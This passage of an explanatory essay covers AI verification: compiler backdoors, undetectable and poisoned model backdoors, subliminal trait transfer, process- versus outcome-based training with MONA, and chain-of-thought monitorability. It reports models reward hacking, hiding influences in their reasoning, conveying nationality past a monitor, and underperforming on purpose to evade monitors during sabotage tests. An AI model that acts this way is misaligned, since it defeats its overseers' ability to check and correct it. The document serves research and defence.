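1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
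2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output of the second step, byte by byte, with the suspect compiler.

The program from the first step will not match the suspect compiler, because two compilers translate the same source code differently. But if the second compiler is uncompromised, that program behaves as the source code specifies, and so does the suspect compiler if it is also uncompromised. The two should therefore produce identical machine code when they compile the same source code. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's changes, the output of the second step lacks them, so the comparison fails.

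The second compiler can be slow or even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this compilation. The method fails if both compilers insert the same change. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing it, both would contain it one time in 10,000. But if both descend from the same tampered ancestor, the second compiler adds no protection. The compilers must also give the same output each time, since a compiler that writes the date into its output will fail the comparison even if no one has tampered with it. The machine that makes the comparison also has to report the result correctly.

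A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to read that code, because a malicious instruction written openly there would pass the check. The check does make reading the source worthwhile again. The people who ran Alpöge's proof through several kernels reasoned similarly.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A trained AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, of which there may be billions. It has no source code that states what it should do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it use a secret key to get any application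 approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor "undetectable" if no efficient test can determine, noticeably better than by guessing, whether a given classifier came from the honest training procedure or from one that plants the backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the classifier. In the weaker "black-box" version of the definition, the tester can only submit applications and see the decisions. In the stronger "white-box" version, the tester also gets all the weights and the training data.

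"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet commerce already assumes. The proofs for white-box backdoors assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. One of the two white-box constructions relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers also use to design codes. The white-box proofs cover only a few simple kinds of model, such as a network with a single hidden layer, and do not show that anyone can hide a backdoor in a large language model from a tester who has its weights.

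Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Suppose 2% of the classifiers from companies like the bank's supplier have an undetectable backdoor. Any efficient test passes those classifiers practically as often as it passes clean ones, so by Bayes' rule, the chance that a classifier has a backdoor is still about 2% after it passes. The bank can measure accuracy itself, but it has to judge the risk of a backdoor by what it knows about the company.

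Many attackers have less control than the company in this example and can only slip examples with planted labels into data that somebody else will train on. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that these attackers can't keep the rule for triggering the backdoor secret in the way a cryptographic key is secret. The model learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples could run the same training and learn it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, every backdoor that worked for the attacker could also be reconstructed. The proof doesn't cover backdoors planted through the weights or the randomness of training. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which somebody who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have.

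### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may be able to make a backdoor useless even if it can't tell whether there is one. Training the classifier a little further might disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive such training. Adding random noise to each application might wipe out a small secret alteration, but only if the bank knows how large the alteration could be. A company that expects the noise can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations, and enough noise to disrupt those might ruin the classifier.

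Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes limit or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility, an older idea in which someone works out the answer to one question by asking randomly chosen questions. Suppose a model should multiply any whole number from 0 to 999 by seven and keep the last three digits, but its supplier has rigged the answer for 123, which should be 861. A user who wants the correct answer picks a random number, say 600, and asks the model about 600 and about 723, which is 123 + 600. The model answers 200 and 061. Subtracting 200 from 061 gives −139, and adding 1,000 gives 861.

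The model never receives 123, so the rigged answer doesn't matter. Each of the two questions is equally likely to be any number in the range. If the model is wrong about 1% of numbers, the user gets a wrong answer at most 2% of the time, and can lower that rate by repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer.

The example works because the correct answers follow a simple rule that the user can exploit. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that their results depend on such properties of the correct answers, not on the model, which an attacker may have chosen. Nobody knows a comparable rule for who will repay a loan, so this trick would not help the bank.

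### A trait passed on through numbers

Data can also carry a flaw that nobody planted. Developers often train one model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of another, the "teacher". They call this distillation and use it, for example, to make cheaper models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits of its teacher from data unrelated to those traits. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

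In the best-known experiment, the researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered the results so that only numbers remained, and trained a second model, the student, on them without the instruction about owls. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that in tests with GPT-4.1, students asked for their favourite animal or tree named their teacher's more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teachers wrote computer code instead of numbers. In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers, and its student did too, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the data.

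In a control experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was built on Qwen, a different company's model. The student did not acquire the preference, so the numbers probably did not contain a code for "owl" that any model could learn.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated traits and repeated the control. Three of the four authors also worked on the original study. In one experiment, the researchers trained a teacher to count the letters in a text and had it answer unrelated questions. They removed answers with words about counting or spelling and trained students on the rest.

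| Trait of the teacher | Student's training data | Student with the trait | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts letters correctly | Unrelated answers | 44.1% | 26.6% (teacher without the training) |
| Counts letters correctly, student from a different base model | Unrelated answers | 9.5% | 9.3% (teacher without the training) |
| Answers in French if the question contains a woman's name | Numbers | 23.5% | 0.0% (questions with a man's name) |
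| Cheats at computer chess | Numbers | 58.3% | 10.9% (model before training) |

The student from a different base model could learn to count letters, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%, but it didn't learn this from the teacher's unrelated answers. The French example is a backdoor, and it passed to students that had seen no names and no French in this training.

For the French and chess results in the table, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next number, which contain far more information than the numbers themselves. The French backdoor also transferred when the students learned from the numbers alone, but this took 50 times as many sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0%.

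### Why related models share traits

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students and teachers that start from the same weights. A model with only two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, illustrates the idea. The model answers number questions with a + b, and its liking for owls equals a. Training a copy to like owls raises a to 1, and this copy becomes the teacher. As a side effect, the teacher now answers number questions with 1 instead of 0.

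A student starts with both weights at 0 and is then trained to give the teacher's answer to number questions. Because both weights contribute equally to the answer, training raises them equally until each is ½. This raises the student's liking for owls from 0 to ½, although its training data never mentioned owls. A model from another family, whose number answers are b + c and whose liking for owls is still a, learns the same numbers by raising b and c, so its liking for owls stays at 0.

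The general argument, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents it, treats a model's weights as a point in space. Let εΔ be the move from the shared starting point to the teacher, and let δ be the student's move during training. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by

|δ|² − 2ε δ·Δ.

In the example, the teacher's move is (1, 0) and the student's is (½, ½). The squared distance between them changes by ½ − 1 = −½, so the student ends up closer to the teacher. If δ·Δ is positive, a small enough move always brings the student closer. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student in such a direction, whatever the outputs are about.

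*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the student's first step. Later steps start from other points and may go in a different direction, particularly if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. The theorem also doesn't establish how much of any particular trait the student will acquire.

### What the filter missed

The filter in the owl experiment removed everything in which a reader could have recognised an owl, but the preference still reached the student because it wasn't in anything a reader could recognise. The numbers must have contained information about the teacher, since the student learned from them, but the effect of that information depended on the student's weights. A person who reads two lists of numbers, one from the owl teacher and one from an ordinary teacher, cannot tell which will produce a student that likes owls.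 A record of which model wrote each list would show which one came from the owl teacher.

A statistician can detect some of the information. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often biased teachers began their answers with each number, then replaced all the numbers in a set of lists with random ones that had the same frequencies. These artificial lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small models from the Pythia family, but only 5% to 36% in models from the OLMo family. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers greatly weakened the effect in a larger model, so the order of the numbers seems to matter in that model. A judge who noticed an unusual frequency could suspect that something had influenced the data, but she could not tell from the frequency whether that was a harmless liking for owls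 or a tendency to cheat.

A judge could also train a student on the data and test the student, but she would have to think of the right trait to test for and the right circumstances to test it in. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a student on numbers from a teacher that liked wolves. The training data opened with a standard instruction that began "You are Qwen". The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test questions opened with the same instruction, but in only 13% when they didn't.

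### How far the effect reaches

Nief and colleagues, who had no part in the original study, found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. They consider it fragile because it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small Pythia model after training all its weights.

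Researchers also disagree about how closely related the models have to be. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting weights. The theorem does not imply this, because it covers only models that do share them. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though with number data it was usually much weaker than between matching models. When Pythia students came from the same model as their teachers, 97% acquired more of the preference than any control student, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, and the typical gain was 0.8 points.

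In a second training method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. With this method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students from the same model as their teacher. They also cite work by others in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Most of their own detailed experiments used very small models and harmless preferences, so the rates may not apply to commercial systems. But a developer can't assume that data from an unrelated model is safe, particularly if it contains more than numbers.

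### When the record is wrong

A judge therefore has good reason to ask where a program, model or dataset came from. The answer often comes from the supplier, and a supplier who would hide a backdoor would also lie about the model's history. Honest suppliers can also be wrong. For example, a company may sell a dataset as the work of human contractors without knowing that some of them used a chatbot.

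A digital signature helps only by showing that a file is exactly the one a company released. Thompson's compiler was the official one, so a valid signature would just have made people trust it more.

An accurate record of how a program was made can also omit the step that was tampered with. In the white-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest company uses the agreed training data and follows the agreed procedure exactly. It tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure needs at the start. The bank could have a full and accurate record of the data and code and still learn nothing about the backdoor. The company could even publish the random numbers, because no efficient test can distinguish them from properly generated ones.

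The record may need to cover the teacher's training as well as its name. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it. When the statements came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but they passed on substantially less of it. So knowing how biased a teacher is isn't enough to tell how biased its students will be. The teacher may also have learned from another model, which learned from a third. If each record in such a chain has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten records are all right is only about 60%.

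A judge can rely less on the supplier's word if she controls part of the process. The bank could provide the random numbers, or get them from several servers that generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. It could also demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. Such proofs also suit a customer who knows which procedure she wants and lacks only the computers to run it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case of a bank that hires the company for its expertise and so can't specify the procedure in advance.

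The hospital can check its dosing program more easily. It can compile the two hundred lines with two unrelated compilers, run both versions for every patient, and call a pharmacist whenever the doses differ. If one compiler has added an instruction to double the dose, the hospital will find out the first time the instruction takes effect, before the patient receives the drug.

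## Training an AI on its steps or on its results

A hospital that buys a finished program has to find out what it can about how the program was made. A company that trains an AI is in a stronger position because it chooses which behaviour to reward. In outcome-based training, the company rewards good final results, however the AI reaches them. In process-based training, it rewards individual steps that a person can examine and endorse.

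Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process-based training in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They worked at Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and one of their examples is the question of whether somebody should take iron supplements. Developers could train a single network to answer such questions, and adjust all of it towards whatever readers rate highly. Or they could divide the work as a careful person would, and train each part separately on people's demonstrations and feedback. One part clarifies the question (what kind of iron, and for what benefit?) and another searches for studies. Others check whether each study is a randomised trial, whether its subjects resemble the person asking, and whether it has glaring flaws. The last part summarises the studies that remain.

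People who understand these steps have a reason to trust the answer even if nobody ever learns whether the iron helped. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

They give two arguments for training an AI on its steps. For many important questions, such as the effects of a vaccine over several decades, the results arrive too late to train on. Outcome-based training therefore suits tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. They also expect that a capable enough AI rewarded for results will eventually find ways to make the results look good, such as tampering with a sensor if that is the easiest way to improve a measurement.

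But they also saw why developers might choose outcomes. Adjusting every part of a system towards one overall measure nearly always improves that measure, although the parts then stop doing the separate jobs that people understood. Developers of programs for recognising images and processing language had already adopted this approach. A commenter on Ought's essay added that people have limited time for supervising AIs, and might do more good by using it to specify the outcome better than to improve a complicated chain of steps.

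### Two early experiments

Researchers first compared the two approaches on mathematics, where both the answer and the steps are easy to mark. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They gave one version of their language model five worked examples, then trained it on those of its own attempts that ended in the right number. They trained another version to imitate full solutions that people had written. Each model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers chose among them either by taking the most common answer or by scoring them with a reward model. People also checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each model for faulty steps.

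| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps behind right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's full solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's full solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
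| People's full solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

A judge who checked only the answers would find almost no difference between the models in the first two rows, but out of 100 problems, the first model solved about 61 with sound reasoning and the second about 69. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the right answer of 12.

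The rates of faulty reasoning are rough, because the people marking the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a step counts as faulty only when both markers say so, and rises to 31.7% if one marker is enough.

Uesato and colleagues were surprised that the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with people's marks for individual steps more often (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model's scores to train the outcome-based model, instead of rewarding right answers directly, faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an AI manipulates its users and they report being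 more satisfied.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model and harder problems. The OpenAI team hired people to mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. If an eight-step solution ends in a wrong answer, these labels show which step contains the first mistake, while an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere.

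They used the labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is right. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A ten-step solution with every step at 99% scores 90%. If one step falls to 30%, the score falls to 27%. For each of 500 test problems, a version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions, and each method picked one. The step-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the answer-trained one for 72.4%. Choosing the most common answer was right for 69.6%. The step-trained model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from, so it seems to have been less likely than the other methods to pick a wrong solution from a large set.

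The two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the step-trained model's set included more of the convincing wrong ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which only the kind of label differed. They used their best reward model to label solutions in place of human markers, and the step-trained model again did better. But they never used either kind of reward model to train the AI that wrote the solutions. Their experiment shows which kind of feedback produces a reward model that better assesses solutions from a fixed source, but not what happens when an AI is trained to score well on that model.

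### Why reasoning models learned from results

That problem was one reason developers returned to training on results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a first version, R1-Zero, earned rewards only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The method was reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a simple program checked the answers. If 4 of the 16 are right, training makes those 4 more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the question adds nothing to the training.

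R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Nobody showed it how to reason, but it learned to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek's researchers thought that training it on human solutions might have held it back, since a model that imitates people can't discover better methods than theirs.

DeepSeek also tried rewarding steps and gave up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons DeepSeek recorded. Outside simple cases, it is hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step is right. If another AI model judges the steps, the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers call this "reward hacking", meaning that an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided using learned reward models to score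 either answers or steps, because a program that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit.

Similar training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has since become a standard way to teach models to reason. In DeepSeek's version, every word of a successful attempt gets the same credit, so training would have strengthened the remark about "2 days in a day" as much as the correct multiplication. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning more readable but the answers slightly worse. DeepSeek also used learned reward models for general helpfulness, where no program can check the answer. It used them only for the last 400 steps of training because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

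Researchers have continued to work on rewarding steps, often without human markers. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several sources of labels for steps. In one, Math-Shepherd, a model finishes the solution many times from the same step, and the step gets a good mark if these attempts tend to reach the right answer. These labels cost little to produce, but they still depend on the step's results. LeanPRM takes its labels from the proof assistant Lean and uses them to train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that any learned judge of steps brings back the gaming that answer-checking programs had removed, and proposes checking steps with fixed rules instead.

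### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A right answer is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning when there are only two answers to choose from. This matters for reward models that critique two responses and pick the better one. Developers use these models to judge work that no simple program can mark, such as consoling a friend, and commonly train them by rewarding correct choices.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such critiques with human critiques of the same responses. They found that 20–30% of correct verdicts typically came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a much smaller model. In one example, a user asks what caused the French Revolution, and the worse response attributes it mainly to Louis XVI's weakness. The reward model judged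 both responses factually correct and chose the better one for its structure. It would presumably choose wrongly if the inaccurate response were better organised.

Guessing alone could produce rates like these. If a model understands 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40, it gets about 80 right, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are guesses. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing on 40 problems would rarely produce even one correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that correct answers to mathematics problems very rarely came with invalid reasoning.

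The figures may understate the quality of some critiques, because the comparison penalises a model for making a sound point that the human critic didn't mention. The researchers also used Gemini to make the comparison, and used only 49 examples to test how well this works. Still, the training results support their account. When they gave two small models an extra reward for critiques that resembled the human ones, the models' verdicts also became more accurate than those of models trained on verdicts alone. A model got this extra reward only if its verdict was correct, so the method combines process-based and outcome-based training.

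### Optimizing one step at a time

Rewarding good steps doesn't prevent an AI from learning to exploit later results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own score and for the rewards that follow it. An AI can therefore learn to choose steps that both look good to its judge and lead to an undeserved reward later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the later rewards from the calculation. Their senior author is Rohin Shah, who argued with Alex Turner about whether AIs should aim for high evaluations. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the training works as follows:

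1. The AI proposes a step, such as a set of tests for a program that it will write next.
2. A judge forecasts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training makes the AI more likely to take steps that score well on their immediate value plus this forecast.
4. The AI carries out the step and proposes another. Nothing that happens later changes the first step's reward.

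The judge's forecast thus takes the place of the later outcome:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the judge's forecast

Suppose the judge scores thorough tests at 0.8 and easy ones at 0.7, and the AI's program will pass 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the judge's score, so thorough tests earn 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, easy tests earn 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7, and the AI learns to write easy tests. MONA rewards the choice of tests by the judge's score alone, so the AI learns to write thorough ones.

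Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that barely solved the problem. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, even though both versions received the same scores for the same steps.

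In their second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. The monitor rarely objected. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

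The third experiment was a simple game with two blocks. The agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the block falling in. An agent trained to plan far enough ahead learned to cover the camera's view with one of the blocks and collect the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block and stopped.

The researchers designed these tasks so that ordinary training would go wrong, and the two that used language models had only two steps each. In another experiment, with auctions, they expected ordinary training to make bidders collude, but the bidders tried it only briefly before competing again. The results show that MONA can prevent gaming that ordinary training produces, but they do not show how often ordinary training produces gaming in practice.

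The forecast must not depend on what happens after the step. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each rewritten application by checking whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision from it. The AI learned to hint at nationality in ways the copy would detect. Math-Shepherd's labels would have the same problem, since they also come from running the task to its end. Even a prediction market can fail, because traders who notice the hidden hint will correctly forecast a high reward.

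MONA also can't stop an AI from cheating within a single step. An AI could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, or flatter a user in one reply. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the judge to evaluate and too small to do serious harm.

### What approving steps leaves open

An AI that runs experiments for a laboratory might, through an error in its permissions, sometimes use computers that belong to other teams. Its experiments would finish sooner and its results would improve, so outcome-based training would strengthen the habit, although nobody intended it. After enough rounds, the AI could become skilled at taking resources that nobody had given it. Under MONA, the AI would earn rewards only for steps that a judge approves in advance, so taking the computers would gain it nothing unless she thought it was a good idea. Even people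 who doubt that MONA will make powerful AIs safe can accept that it removes this danger. In the earlier formula for a passed review, ordinary training selects for bad plans that get past the judge, and MONA removes that selection when the fault lies in how several steps combine.

Training an AI on its steps doesn't remove its incentive to make each step look better than it is. An AI that has to justify its steps may learn to write longer and more persuasive explanations, and eventually misleading ones where the judge can't check the facts. But learning to oversell the next step seems much less dangerous than learning to gather power.

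The more serious doubt is about what the AI does between steps. Developers control what they reward, but they can only hope that the AI isn't planning anything beyond the steps the judge reads. Each step is itself an output, and MONA doesn't limit the thinking that produces it. An AI might work on a problem for five hours and hand over one sentence, and even a written record of those hours might not show how it reached its proposal.

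An AI trained on approval could still come to care about the future. A good judge approves steps she expects to turn out well, so predicting her approval involves predicting what will happen. During training, an AI that wants certain things to happen may do as well as one that wants only approval, and the rewards then strengthen both motives. The difference appears once the AI is capable enough to get what it wants without the judge, and by then it may be too late to correct the AI. Researchers call such a failure "goal misgeneralization". Ought's version of the idea gives some protection, because it divides the work into small parts that each involve little hidden thinking. But a system that can think only briefly between checks may be unable to solve the problems people want a powerful AI to solve.

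Training on approval also limits what the AI can learn to do. After three months on the flattery project, it may have good reasons to ask for an old experiment to be rerun with one setting changed. A judge who spends an afternoon on the request doesn't have that context. If some useless requests look just as good to her, training the AI only on her approval won't teach it to prefer the useful one. To tell them apart, she might have to repeat much of the project herself. The problem is worst for experiments that are valuable for what they might reveal, because she has to understand what the AI doesn't yet know.

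Farquhar and colleagues partly accept this drawback. They give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a blunder but later called it brilliant. A human judge would probably have given it a low score, so an AI trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is only an approximation, a strange plan with a high reward might be brilliant or might exploit a mistake in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

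They also have reason to think the drawback is smaller than it looks. The judge only has to recognise a useful step, not finish the task herself, and her forecasts can be inaccurate. In the block game, agents still did well with very noisy forecasts if training also counted the rewards from a few later steps, and with the right number of steps they avoided the cheating too. Developers can spend far more on forecasts during training than they could in daily use, for instance by commissioning a research team. AIs that learn one step at a time can also behave sensibly over longer periods, much as language models that learn to predict the next word produce coherent paragraphs.

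The MONA paper also proves that its method can do better than imitating an expert. Suppose the forecast for each possible step is the reward an expert would go on to earn after it. The expert's own choice is one of the options, so an AI that always takes the step with the highest total of immediate reward and forecast will earn at least as much as the expert on average, and may earn more.

None of this resolves the worry about goals. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive to cheat over several steps, but that the AI may still cheat because it could have picked up the tendency elsewhere in training. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, preferring better monitoring. They would use it when people can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compare ordinary training against a weak monitor to treating an infection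 with a weak antibiotic, because the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect.

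## Knowing how an AI reached its answer

How much a monitor misses depends on which parts of the AI's process it has access to. Developers can read the AI's written reasoning, examine the activity inside the model, or study the system's past behavior. Two of Soares's grounds for confidence, understanding an AI's thinking and relying on precedent, require this kind of evidence. Written reasoning became less reliable evidence during 2026.

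### What models leave out of their reasoning

Most leading models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. A doctor who asks an AI about a dose might read that it looked up the patient's weight, found the usual range and did the sum. The model generates this text word by word, just as it generates the answer, so the text isn't necessarily an accurate record of how the AI reached that answer. Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't require the text to mention everything that influenced them. Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" to the extent that it reflects what influenced the answer.

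In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model answered C without the hint and A with it, the hint had probably changed the answer, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A reader who assumed that a hint mattered only where the chain of thought mentioned it would misjudge, on average, three-quarters of Claude's hint-driven answers. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers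 and left out the hints.

An explanation that omits an influence is less faulty than one that invents a step. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a hint can shape the written steps even if they don't mention it. Similarly, a student who glimpses the answer 12 on a neighbour's paper may then find a valid way to reach it. Her working shows real steps, but not why she was looking for that number. The models Zaman and Srivastava tested were all fairly small, and for some of them, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Such explanations are enough for a judge who wants to know whether the reasoning supports the answer, but not for one who wants to know whether a hint influenced it.

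The results also depend on which text the researchers read and how they score it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of several model families, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and 0.0% of its final answers. Two other models showed similar gaps, so a user who sees only the answers would learn almost nothing about the hints. An AI judge put overall faithfulness at 69.7%, while a second method scored the same material at 82.6%. Chen's experiment used different tests, so neither figure shows that models have become more honest since then.

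### Monitoring newer models

A monitor can do its job without a complete account of the model's reasoning. In December 2025 OpenAI defined monitorability as how well a monitor can predict what people want to know about an AI's conduct, such as whether it is deceiving them. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, a monitor can catch it even if the text omits much else. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from rival laboratories, calls this kind of monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for safety. One reason it gives for hope is that hard problems force a model to write down intermediate results, much as most people have to write down their working to multiply two five-digit numbers, whether or not they want anyone to see it.

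A model's chain of thought can show how it reached an answer, but OpenAI's researchers expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor this way. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) measures two abilities that make monitoring harder, which are how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. The researchers found that models which predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect substitutes for measuring monitorability itself.

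OpenAI's published assessments of monitorability changed quickly. In December 2025 the company saw no meaningful damage to monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using. In March 2026 it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

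OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in a secret code within ordinary text, which suggests that the danger may mostly be in tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evidence also comes from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI's other tests indicate that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than Sol.

When a model is harder to monitor, some good news about its behaviour is harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. If Astra gets 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80%, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. OpenAI needs evidence from outside the monitor to tell which happened.

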